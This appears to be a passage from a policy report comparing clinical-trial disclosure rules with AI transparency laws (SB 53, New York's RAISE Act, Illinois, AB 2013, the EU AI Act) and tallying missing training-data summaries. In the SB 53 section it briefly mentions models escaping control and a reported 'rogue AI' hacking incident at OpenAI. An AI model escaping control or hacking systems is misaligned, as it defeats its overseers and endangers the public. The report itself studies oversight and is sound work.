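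Studies disagree about whether competition delays reporting. Kao's research, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that after a rival's drug won approval, companies testing competing drugs became about 13% less likely to report results within two years, and those that did report took longer. These companies also held back results from trials that went on to the next stage, so failure alone cannot explain the missing results. Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes a study by Dutch and British researchers in which competition made companies comply sooner, but also change their trials' stated objectives more.

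A company may leave a trial unreported because it has lost interest in the drug, even if it has nothing to hide. *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, from the business school HEC Paris, found no strong evidence that investors' preferences influenced disclosure. It suggests that a company that drops a drug after seeing its rivals' results may not take the time to report its own trial. Patel (2021), in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by holding back whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A company can learn from its rivals' results whether or not it posts its own, so without enforcement it has little commercial reason to go first.

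### Whether unfavourable results come out later

Cochrane's *How long do clinical trials take to publish their results?* pools 204 studies that followed 165,135 trials, 53% of which were published in full in a journal. Trials with positive results had 2.69 times the odds of publication (95% confidence interval 2.02 to 3.60). If half of all trials were positive, about 65% of positive trials and 41% of the rest would be published. Positive trials were published after an average of 2 years, compared with 2.6 years for the others.

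In the same review, the odds of publication were 2.13 times as high for trials with non-industry funding as for trials funded by companies. Companies do better than universities at filing results on a register, which the law requires, but universities do better at publishing in journals, which their researchers need for their careers. Each group seems to put its effort into the kind of reporting that matters most to it.

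The Rennes study shows why asking investigators about their motives is not enough. Of the hospital's 93 completed trials, 57 had no publication of their main result. Investigators gave reasons for 50 of these. Lack of time was the reason for 18, and logistical problems for 12. Journals had rejected papers on seven, and none of those seven had results on a register, which would not have required an editor's approval. Investigators gave negative results as a reason for only three. But when the team compared the trials, those with positive results had 4.70 times the odds of having been published (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 14.11).

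This gap could have arisen even if every investigator told the truth, though some may not have been candid. A doctor with time to write one paper will probably choose the trial that worked, because journals are more likely to publish it, and leave the other until there is more time. Readers then see too few negative trials, just as they would if the doctor had hidden them.

Neither study measures how quickly results reach ClinicalTrials.gov. But the Rennes trials suggest that public institutions, like companies, can have reasons to hold results back, since a public hospital sponsored all 93.

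Interviews offer more direct testimony about companies. *Public reporting of clinical trial findings as an ethical responsibility to participants* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 trial investigators in Canada, all of whom had worked with industry funding. According to the campaign group TranspariMED, the themes that emerged about industry included sponsors' influence over the decision to publish. Such interviews can show that companies sometimes interfere, but not how often.

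### Who answered, and what they could not tell

| Study | People questioned | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo-Wilson and colleagues | Registry administrators at US academic organisations | 366 of 783 accounts |
| Keyes and colleagues | The same group, six years later | 162 of 249 accounts |
| CTTI | Mostly registry staff at universities and companies | 92 of 191 who started |
| Alix-Doucet and colleagues | Investigators on trials with no main publication | 50 of 57 trials |
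| Morrow and colleagues | Canadian trial investigators | 17 of 61 |

The people who answered were probably more conscientious than those who did not. Many of the people Morrow and colleagues interviewed felt that researchers owe it to participants to report results, which may be why they agreed to talk. A sponsor that was hiding results would have little reason to join a survey about reporting, and even less reason to admit it there.

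The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of late reports. If 57% of respondents say that investigators are unsure which trials must report, each organisation could have had dozens of late reports for that reason or one memorable case. To find the share of late reports due to each cause, someone would have to investigate a random sample of overdue trials, with access to their results. The FDA could do this for some trials, since its staff already read sponsors' confidential files before sending a letter.

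### A remedy for each cause

Until someone does that, regulators have to choose remedies without knowing how common each cause is.

| Cause | Remedy that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Too few trained staff | A central registry office, with results forms partly filled in | Costs too much for an organisation that seldom files |
| Nobody in charge | A named person for each trial, and a handover when an investigator leaves | Comes too late for trials whose teams have gone |
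| Confusion about the law | A notice to each sponsor saying whether and when results are due | Coverage can depend on confidential files |
| Repeated quality checks | A list of common mistakes and a practice version of the filing system | Mainly helps sponsors that already file |
| No expected penalty | Frequent small fines, or grant holds that affect one investigator | Also punishes sponsors that are merely confused |
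| Concealment | Fines that grow until the sponsor files | Must exceed what secrecy is worth |

British universities raised their reporting sharply, and seem to have done so through staff and policies. DeVito, Morley and Goldacre interviewed staff who oversee research at universities and public hospitals there. TranspariMED's *How did UK institutions improve clinical trial transparency?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that investment in this work is "essential". Small organisations may not be able to afford it, as Mayo-Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Several could share one trained person, which would be cheaper.

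Regulators can offer help before imposing fines, since a fine doesn't teach sponsors how to fill in a results table. A sponsor that was confused or had forgotten will usually file after a reminder and some assistance. One that still doesn't file is much more likely to want to keep its results secret. Training wouldn't change that, so a fine then makes more sense. The FDA could use its letters to sort sponsors this way if it sent more of them.

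## Legal texts compared: the trial rule and the AI documentation laws

The new AI laws share the trial rule's central idea, a legal duty to publish by a set date, but little else. None of them creates a public register of documents like ClinicalTrials.gov, and a developer usually decides for itself whether a document is due. The wording of these laws therefore affects both the number of failures to comply and the number that outsiders can see.

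### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The Act covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

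A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using its models in-house.

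The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It doesn't have to publish anything after a review that changes nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether that review took place.

A company also commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework. This gives its promises legal force, but makes precise promises riskier than vague ones.

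A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Every report must give seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card or model card, which many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this.

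Other documents go to the state and stay confidential. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public will see only anonymised totals, in yearly reports that begin in 2027.

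The Act defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI, and that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

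Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by releasing a model without a transparency report.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied most of this, including the thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, welcomed this alignment as a way to avoid conflicting state rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency,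 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs from California's in several ways that matter for enforcement:

- Developers must describe their practices "in detail", which California does not demand.
- They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days.
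- A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state's agreement.
- The fine rises to as much as $3 million for each violation after the first.

New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, with large developers sharing the cost. These developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their owners and whom the state should contact. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a valid statement, and it must publish a list of the developers that have filed. It can also write new rules, such as one requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

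Illinois went further than New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour limit for incidents and the same fines as New York's law, and it requires ownership statements from 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions.

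California's legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text, and New York removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The Illinois law is unclear about when developers must start publishing transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the reports among the duties that begin in 2028, but the statute attaches that date only to the framework and the audit, and the law as a whole takes effect in 2027. One argument for 2028 is that a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois won't require until then. The start date makes little practical difference, because a developer that releases a model in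 California must already publish nearly the same report there.

### Training data: California's AB 2013 and the EU

AB 2013, a California law that predates SB 53, requires developers to disclose what they trained their models on, which SB 53 does not. According to an official summary reproduced by CalMatters, developers had to post documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each later release or substantial modification of a generative AI system available to Californians. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it applies to far more companies than SB 53, but it sets no penalty of its own.

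The European Union's AI Act imposes a comparable duty, with a large fine for violations. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, so a missing summary for a model from 2024 is not yet late.

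The EU covers safety documents separately, in the safety chapter of its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers who sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a risk report for each model, while the public gets at most a shortened version. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of risk and harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any of the state laws. But Europeans may learn more about a model's safety tests from the documents that California requires.

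### What changed during 2026

SB 53 seems to have come through California's 2026 session unamended, but the legislature passed two laws on independent verification of AI systems, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia, though the governor's office described the new standards for outside audits as the first in the nation, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The new laws may make auditors easier to find, but SB 53 still doesn't require a developer to hire one.

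The federal government is the bigger threat to the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two earlier attempts in Congress had failed. According to CSIS, one was a ten-year ban on state AI legislation that Congress dropped from a budget bill. WilmerHale reports that heads of AI companies met Trump at the end of September 2026 to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so an act of Congress could end these duties before anyone has enforced them.

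The European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" in November 2025 to amend the AI Act. Its main purpose was to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. It did not propose delaying the training summary.

### The laws side by side

The table compares the trial rule with the AI laws that set their own penalties. No official list of the developers exists yet, so the numbers of parties the AI laws bind are rough guesses.

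| | Trial rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois | EU training summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Last data on the main outcome | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California | Placing a model on the EU market |
| Deadline | One year later | At release | At release | At release | At release; August 2027 for older models |
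| Central public register | ClinicalTrials.gov | None | Only a list of developers that have filed ownership statements | Same as New York | None for summaries |
| Who can see that a document is missing | Anyone, for most trials | Anyone, if the model is clearly new and covered | Same as California | Same, plus the auditor from 2028 | Anyone, if the model is clearly covered |
| Who checks the content | Library staff, for errors | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | AI Office, if it chooses to |
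| Parties bound | Thousands of sponsors | Probably fewer than 20 large developers | Same as California | Same as California | Probably dozens |
| Enforcer | FDA; NIH through grants | Attorney General | Attorney General; new state office for ownership statements | Attorney General; state emergency agency for ownership statements | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $15,107 a day, after a Notice and 30 days to file | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
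| Permitted redaction | Trade secrets and personal details in the protocol and analysis plan | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Same as California | Same as California | No redactions, but the summary may leave out trade secrets |

The lists of developers in New York and Illinois will be the closest thing to an official denominator for measuring compliance with the state laws. But a developer that never files an ownership statement won't appear on them, much as an unregistered trial never enters the Oxford counts. The lists will also cover companies, not models, so they won't show how many reports each company owes.

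Opinions differ on how well the state can check what developers publish. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General. The law's text supports the critics on this point, since it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not require any official to read the published frameworks and transparency reports.

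Under the trial rule, National Library of Medicine staff check every submission for errors, but not for whether the sponsor has followed its own plan. An Illinois auditor will have to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. If the auditors are good, Illinois will have a stronger check on content than the trial register has ever had.

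### Who decides that a document is due

An outsider can usually work out from the register when a trial's results are due, and the Oxford counts relied on this. To do the same for an AI model, the outsider first has to know whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and many developers don't disclose how many they used. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a model can pass the threshold after its first release. The outsider also has to know whether the release counts as deployment. Under SB 53, it doesn't if the developer shares the model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it, which might exempt a limited preview for testers.

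The hardest question is whether an updated model is "substantially modified". SB 53 doesn't define the term but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. For example, two companies could each release an update after the same amount of extra training. The first company's framework counts any update that scores much higher on a test of hacking ability, and its update does. The second company's framework counts only updates that double the computing power used in training, and its update doesn't. The first company has to produce a report and the second can say that it doesn't, though the two updates may be equally dangerous. The Attorney General could argue in court that the second company's rule is too loose, but would probably need internal test results to show it.

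Those results are most likely to come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. New York's law has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But the review does not extend to the term "substantially modified". Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

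The AI laws make the most important missing reports easy to spot, because a company cannot sell a new flagship model in secret, and a journalist can check on launch day whether there is a system card. Updates and models that a company uses only in-house are much harder to check. Clinical trials have no equivalent of a public launch, so a trial can start and finish without the public hearing of it.

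### A report at release instead of a year later

By the time a trial report falls due, the team may have moved on, and missing the deadline doesn't stop the sponsor from doing anything it wants. A transparency report falls due when the developer is most eager to release the model. The team that tested the model is still in place, and the company can require staff to finish the report before launch. In this respect the report is more like trial registration, which sponsors usually complete on time, than like trial results. That gives some reason to expect AI developers to publish these reports more punctually than sponsors report trial results.

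The comparison is limited because the state laws don't require anyone to approve a model before release, whereas a journal editor can refuse a paper on an unregistered trial. A developer that hasn't finished its report can launch anyway and publish later. SB 53 has no separate penalty for lateness, only one for failing to publish "a compliant document". The Attorney General could argue that a report published three weeks after launch counts as a failure to publish, and the developer could reply that it did publish the report.

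If lateness does count, SB 53 is stricter than the trial rule in one respect, because it has no equivalent of the 30 days that the FDA must allow before a daily fine can start.

The early deadline also limits what the report can contain. Trial sponsors have had a year to analyse what happened to the patients, while a report at launch describes what the developer's tests found before the public used the model. If users discover a dangerous ability a month later, the developer doesn't have to add it to the report unless it releases a substantially modified version. A company in a hurry to launch may also write a thin report, which is harder to spot than a missing one.

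Delay matters more for AI documents than for trial results because models go out of date quickly. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so trial results that arrive two years late can still change how they treat patients. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, a safety report that arrives a year late describes a model that few people still use.

### The fine compared with the revenue

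By definition, a large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The table shows how long a company would take to earn that much, and the largest fine it would risk under the EU rules.

| Annual revenue | Time to earn $1 million | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
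| $10 billion | 53 minutes | $300 million |
| $50 billion | 11 minutes | $1.5 billion |

The $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois equals about two days of revenue for the smallest company covered.

The trial law can be harsher for a single missing document. At the current $15,107 a day, the maximum fine for one trial would pass $1 million about 66 days after the 30-day grace period ended. Sponsors of any size could face this fine, including small drug companies with no revenue. SB 53's $1 million limit stays the same however long a report is missing, unless a court counts each day as a separate violation, a question the Act does not settle. A developer could also face several fines, for example for a missing report, a misleading statement and a failure to follow its framework.

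The two laws differ most in how many cases the enforcer has to handle. The FDA has a small staff to pursue thousands of overdue trials. California's Attorney General has perhaps a dozen or two companies to watch, all with well-known products. A small fine that a company is very likely to pay may deter it more than a large one that it will almost certainly escape.

### When paying the fine is cheaper than disclosing

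A company that obeys a disclosure law may expose itself to claims that cost far more than the fine. Suppose a developer expects to pay a fine F with probability p if it publishes nothing. Publishing would raise the chance of losing a lawsuit worth L by an amount d. If money is all that counts, the developer saves by staying silent whenever

p × F < d × L.

Training data is the clearest case. A hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue has trained its model on a collection of pirated books. Naming the collection in a public summary would raise its chance of losing a $1 billion copyright claim by 2 percentage points, so publishing has an expected cost of $20 million. Even a certain fine of $1 million would be a twentieth of that. Under AB 2013, which sets no fine, the developer would save even more by not publishing. Under the EU law, the maximum fine is $300 million, so publishing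 would be cheaper if the chance of paying that fine were more than 1 in 15.

The argument is weaker for safety documents. Victims of a future attack could use a published risk assessment to show that the company knew of the danger, but their lawyers could probably obtain an unpublished one once they sued. Publishing therefore adds less to the company's legal risk than it does for training data, where claimants might otherwise never learn that they had a case. Breaking a disclosure law could also count against the company in court.

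Organisations do not decide whether to comply on money alone. Most trial sponsors eventually file their results, although they face little risk of a fine. AI developers also have reputations to protect with business customers and governments, who may refuse to buy from a company that openly ignores a safety law.

A developer with something to hide can publish a vague document, which is much less conspicuous than publishing nothing. For example, a training summary that mentions only "publicly available web data" and licensed material gives copyright holders little useful information. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets but not facts that would merely help someone sue them, and developers must describe what they redacted and why. These rules do not cover information that the developer never included.

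## First counts and disputes: AI documents published, missing and contested

No official list shows which documents AI developers must publish under the new laws, so outsiders have to compile their own. The best one covers the EU's training summaries. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab search for these summaries, grade them and list the models that appear to lack one. By early December 2026 they had found 80 summaries and judged another 46 to be missing. The public record under California's laws is much smaller, consisting of a few early filings, a complaint about one OpenAI model, and a July 2026 incident that the law did not cover.

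### How the Dublin researchers find and grade summaries

The AI Act requires developers to publish the training-content summary "in the same context" as the model but does not name a place. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) ran web searches and read model download pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They began with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and by January 2026 had found no summary from any of the six.

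The researchers then used an index of open-source models to find four summaries. These came from Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models; the Swiss AI Initiative; SpeakLeash, an open project that builds a Polish model; and Bria AI, which makes image generators. The researchers also graded a Microsoft file laid out much like the official template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the legal summary.

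The template is a six-page form, which the researchers broke into 242 questions. The field for the developer's name and contact details, for example, became four: whether there is a name, whether it identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether they are more specific than a general address. An evaluator marks each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the mark by a weight between 1 and 25. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. If there were only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a summary that fully answered only the first would score 25 out of 26, or 96%, and one that fully answered only the second would score 4%.

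Each summary gets one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can access and understand it).

Several choices in the method affect the grades:

- The researchers set the weights themselves and had not yet tested them with copyright holders, developers or regulators.
- They count optional fields as if the law required them, so a developer that does only the legal minimum loses points.
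- They skip questions that don't apply. This helps developers with simple data, such as Bria, which says it trains only on licensed material and so has little to disclose.
- They assume that a statement is true unless something in the summary contradicts it.

The last choice matters most because the grades measure how much a developer has written and how clearly, so a detailed but false summary could earn an A.

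### From four summaries to eighty

| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4, one per provider | Not counted | |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The March figure comes from the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), which describes all four providers as small, open-source or both. The August count comes from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the latest count comes from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page the researchers keep up to date.

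The legal duty was the same in March as in August, but on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, test models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In March, the researchers had guessed in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the large developers were exploiting the year between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a commentary from a European think tank, had already described a "game of chicken" in which each developer waited for another to publish the first full summary.

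The burst of publication before August fits both accounts, and it is the best evidence so far that the prospect of a fine leads developers to publish AI documents. It isn't conclusive, because developers had also had more time to learn the template, and once one large company had published, the others had an example to copy.

Between August and December the number of summaries doubled, but the share of listed models that had one did not rise. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and the list wrongly includes some summaries and omits others.

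The lab includes models released before the duty began in the found column but leaves them out of the missing column. These older models do not need a summary until August 2027. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers may leave gaps in those summaries if they explain why the information is unavailable. Microsoft has published summaries early for at least 12 older models, including Phi-1 from 2023. Without Microsoft's 12, the December share falls to 68 of 114, or 60%.

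The missing column is also too short. None of its 46 models is Chinese. The lab wrote in August that it could find only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since published summaries, but Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and Moonshot, which the lab named among the Chinese companies that had recently released models, are in neither column. Two OpenAI models released after the duty began, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, are also in neither column, unless a summary filed under another name covers them, so 63% is probably too high.

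The count probably also errs in the other direction, because it treats summaries that the researchers could not find as missing. They found some only by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. A less patient copyright holder would probably have given up, which defeats the purpose of a public summary, but putting a summary where few people will find it is a different failure from not publishing one.

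When the count is by company instead, 28 of the 32 providers in the two lists (88%) have published at least one summary. Adding the five Chinese companies lowers this to 28 of 37, or 76%.

### Late summaries

The AI Accountability Lab's count does not measure lateness. A developer must publish the summary when it puts the model on the EU market, but the lab's two columns record only whether a summary exists on the day of the count. The lab's *Methodology* includes a question about timeliness, but its weight is only 3 on a scale that runs to 25, so a developer could publish a year late with little effect on its score.

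But some dates are public. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the researchers reported in early March 2026 that Google had not published a summary for any model. The December list includes one for Gemini 3 Pro, so that summary was at least three months late. The same reasoning applies to Mistral Large 3, which Mistral released at the start of December 2025.

The record is better for newer models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model on 23 July 2026 and last updated its summary the next day. The lab's *Claude Opus 4.1* gives a release date of 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began, and the researchers have found no summary sixteen months later. Its *Claude Opus 4.5* reports no summary for that model either, which was released on 24 November 2025.

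Calculating an on-time rate for all 126 models would require each model's release date and the date its summary was first published. The lab's pages give the release date and the date of the last update, which can show that a summary was on time but not always that it was late.

### Which models lack a summary

The table shows the listed entries for the larger developers and a few others. Some entries cover more than one model.

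| Provider | Found | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | 0 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 |
| Cohere | 1 | 3 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |

Of the 46 missing summaries, 36 belong to companies that have published at least one for another model. These companies have read the template and have staff who can fill it in, so ignorance of the duty cannot explain the missing summaries. Only four companies on the list (IBM, Almawave, Writer and ServiceNow) have published no summary that the researchers could find.

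Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for versions 4.1 to 4.6, and it has summaries for every listed version from 4.7 onwards. It seems to have started with one release in 2026 and not gone back to cover earlier versions.

Google's 14 are mostly variants: the smaller Flash models, robotics models, and image and video generators. Google has published broad documents for whole families, such as "Gemini Pro", even where it trained the models within a family quite differently. The lab objects that nobody can then tell which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral write separate summaries for related models, and these often differ.

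OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, it may not legally owe a second summary unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. Outsiders don't know how the two are related. The lab plans to count such cases as separate models in future, which will increase the number of summaries counted as missing even if developers change nothing.

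### What the published summaries leave out

The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by early December.

| Grade | Minimum score | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 95% | 2 | 7 |
| A | 90% | 4 | 0 |
| B+ | 80% | 7 | 4 |
| B | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| C+ | 60% | 24 | 9 |
| C | 50% | 22 | 17 |
| D+ | 40% | 1 | 24 |
| D | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| F | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The lab labels a C "marginal" and describes a document with that grade as "not transparent and useful". By that standard, 44 of the 64 summaries (69%) fail on usefulness and 25 (39%) fail on transparency.

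Only ten summaries earned at least a B for both transparency and usefulness. They came from the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria, Hugging Face and Domyn. Every OpenAI summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic and Meta also received a D+ for usefulness on all their summaries, while Google and Mistral received a C. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 ranked last, with a D and an F. When asked whether public data had gone into the model, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

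Small developers do better partly because they have less to lose by disclosing. An open project that has already released its data reveals nothing new by listing it. But small developers' summaries do show that the form is not too hard to complete, as the researchers pointed out in March, so a company with thousands of employees can fill it in too.

The summary for Claude Opus 5 is typical of those from large developers. It scored 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. Anthropic describes its web crawlers well but names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It does not name the services from which it collected user data or the models that generated its synthetic data.

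In August the lab also found similar gaps elsewhere. Common Crawl is released in dated versions, and most developers do not say which one they used, so a website owner cannot check whether it included a particular page. The template also requires a list of the sites that the developer's own crawlers copied most, but in August no developer had named any. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and site owners need those names to block them. Others wrote that they "may use" a method to filter out illegal material, which leaves open whether they did. No summary mentioned any data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training.

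These omissions hurt the people the summary is supposed to help. For example, a publisher that wants to know whether a developer copied its articles learns only that the developer copied a large part of the web. The low grades for usefulness reflect this problem, even if one disagrees with some of the weights.

The lab says that low-quality summaries are "potentially in breach", but only the AI Office, and eventually the courts, can decide whether a summary graded D+ breaks the law.

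### Replies from developers and the AI Office's inquiry

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. By then the template had been public for almost six months. The researchers also wrote to the four providers whose summaries they had graded, but only the Swiss team replied. It accepted the criticisms and promised to address them in its next summary, but that summary scored slightly lower for transparency, with a B+ instead of an A.

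The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after it gained the power to do so, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected developers to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

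*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients and two lines of inquiry. One covers the safety of the most advanced models. The other covers copyright and transparency, and focuses on developers that had skipped voluntary talks with the office and had not published training summaries. The Dublin researchers, citing Euractiv, also say the office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

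If the figure of 30 is right, the office wrote within a month to about as many developers as have ever published a summary.

No fine can follow quickly, because the Commission's rules of procedure for fining AI developers were still a draft in October 2026, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Under the draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer that receives a request for information in 2026 could therefore still be fined in the 2030s.

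### The first filings under California's AB 2013

California's training data law produced its first documents on time, but only from two companies. The law requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 items, such as the data's sources, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether it includes personal information. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reviewed the filings by OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-January 2026 and noted that there were none from other developers.

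Both companies addressed the 12 items, but neither named a dataset. They listed broad categories: public information, data from business partners, data from users and paid evaluators, and synthetic data. OpenAI wrote that its data includes material "that may be protected by copyright" and did not explain how it collects public data. Anthropic said that it uses a general-purpose web crawler and that its approach is standard in the industry.

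*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the aim of such laws to that of nutrition labels, which give shoppers clear and digestible information. These filings name only broad categories, like a food label that lists plants, animals and additives.

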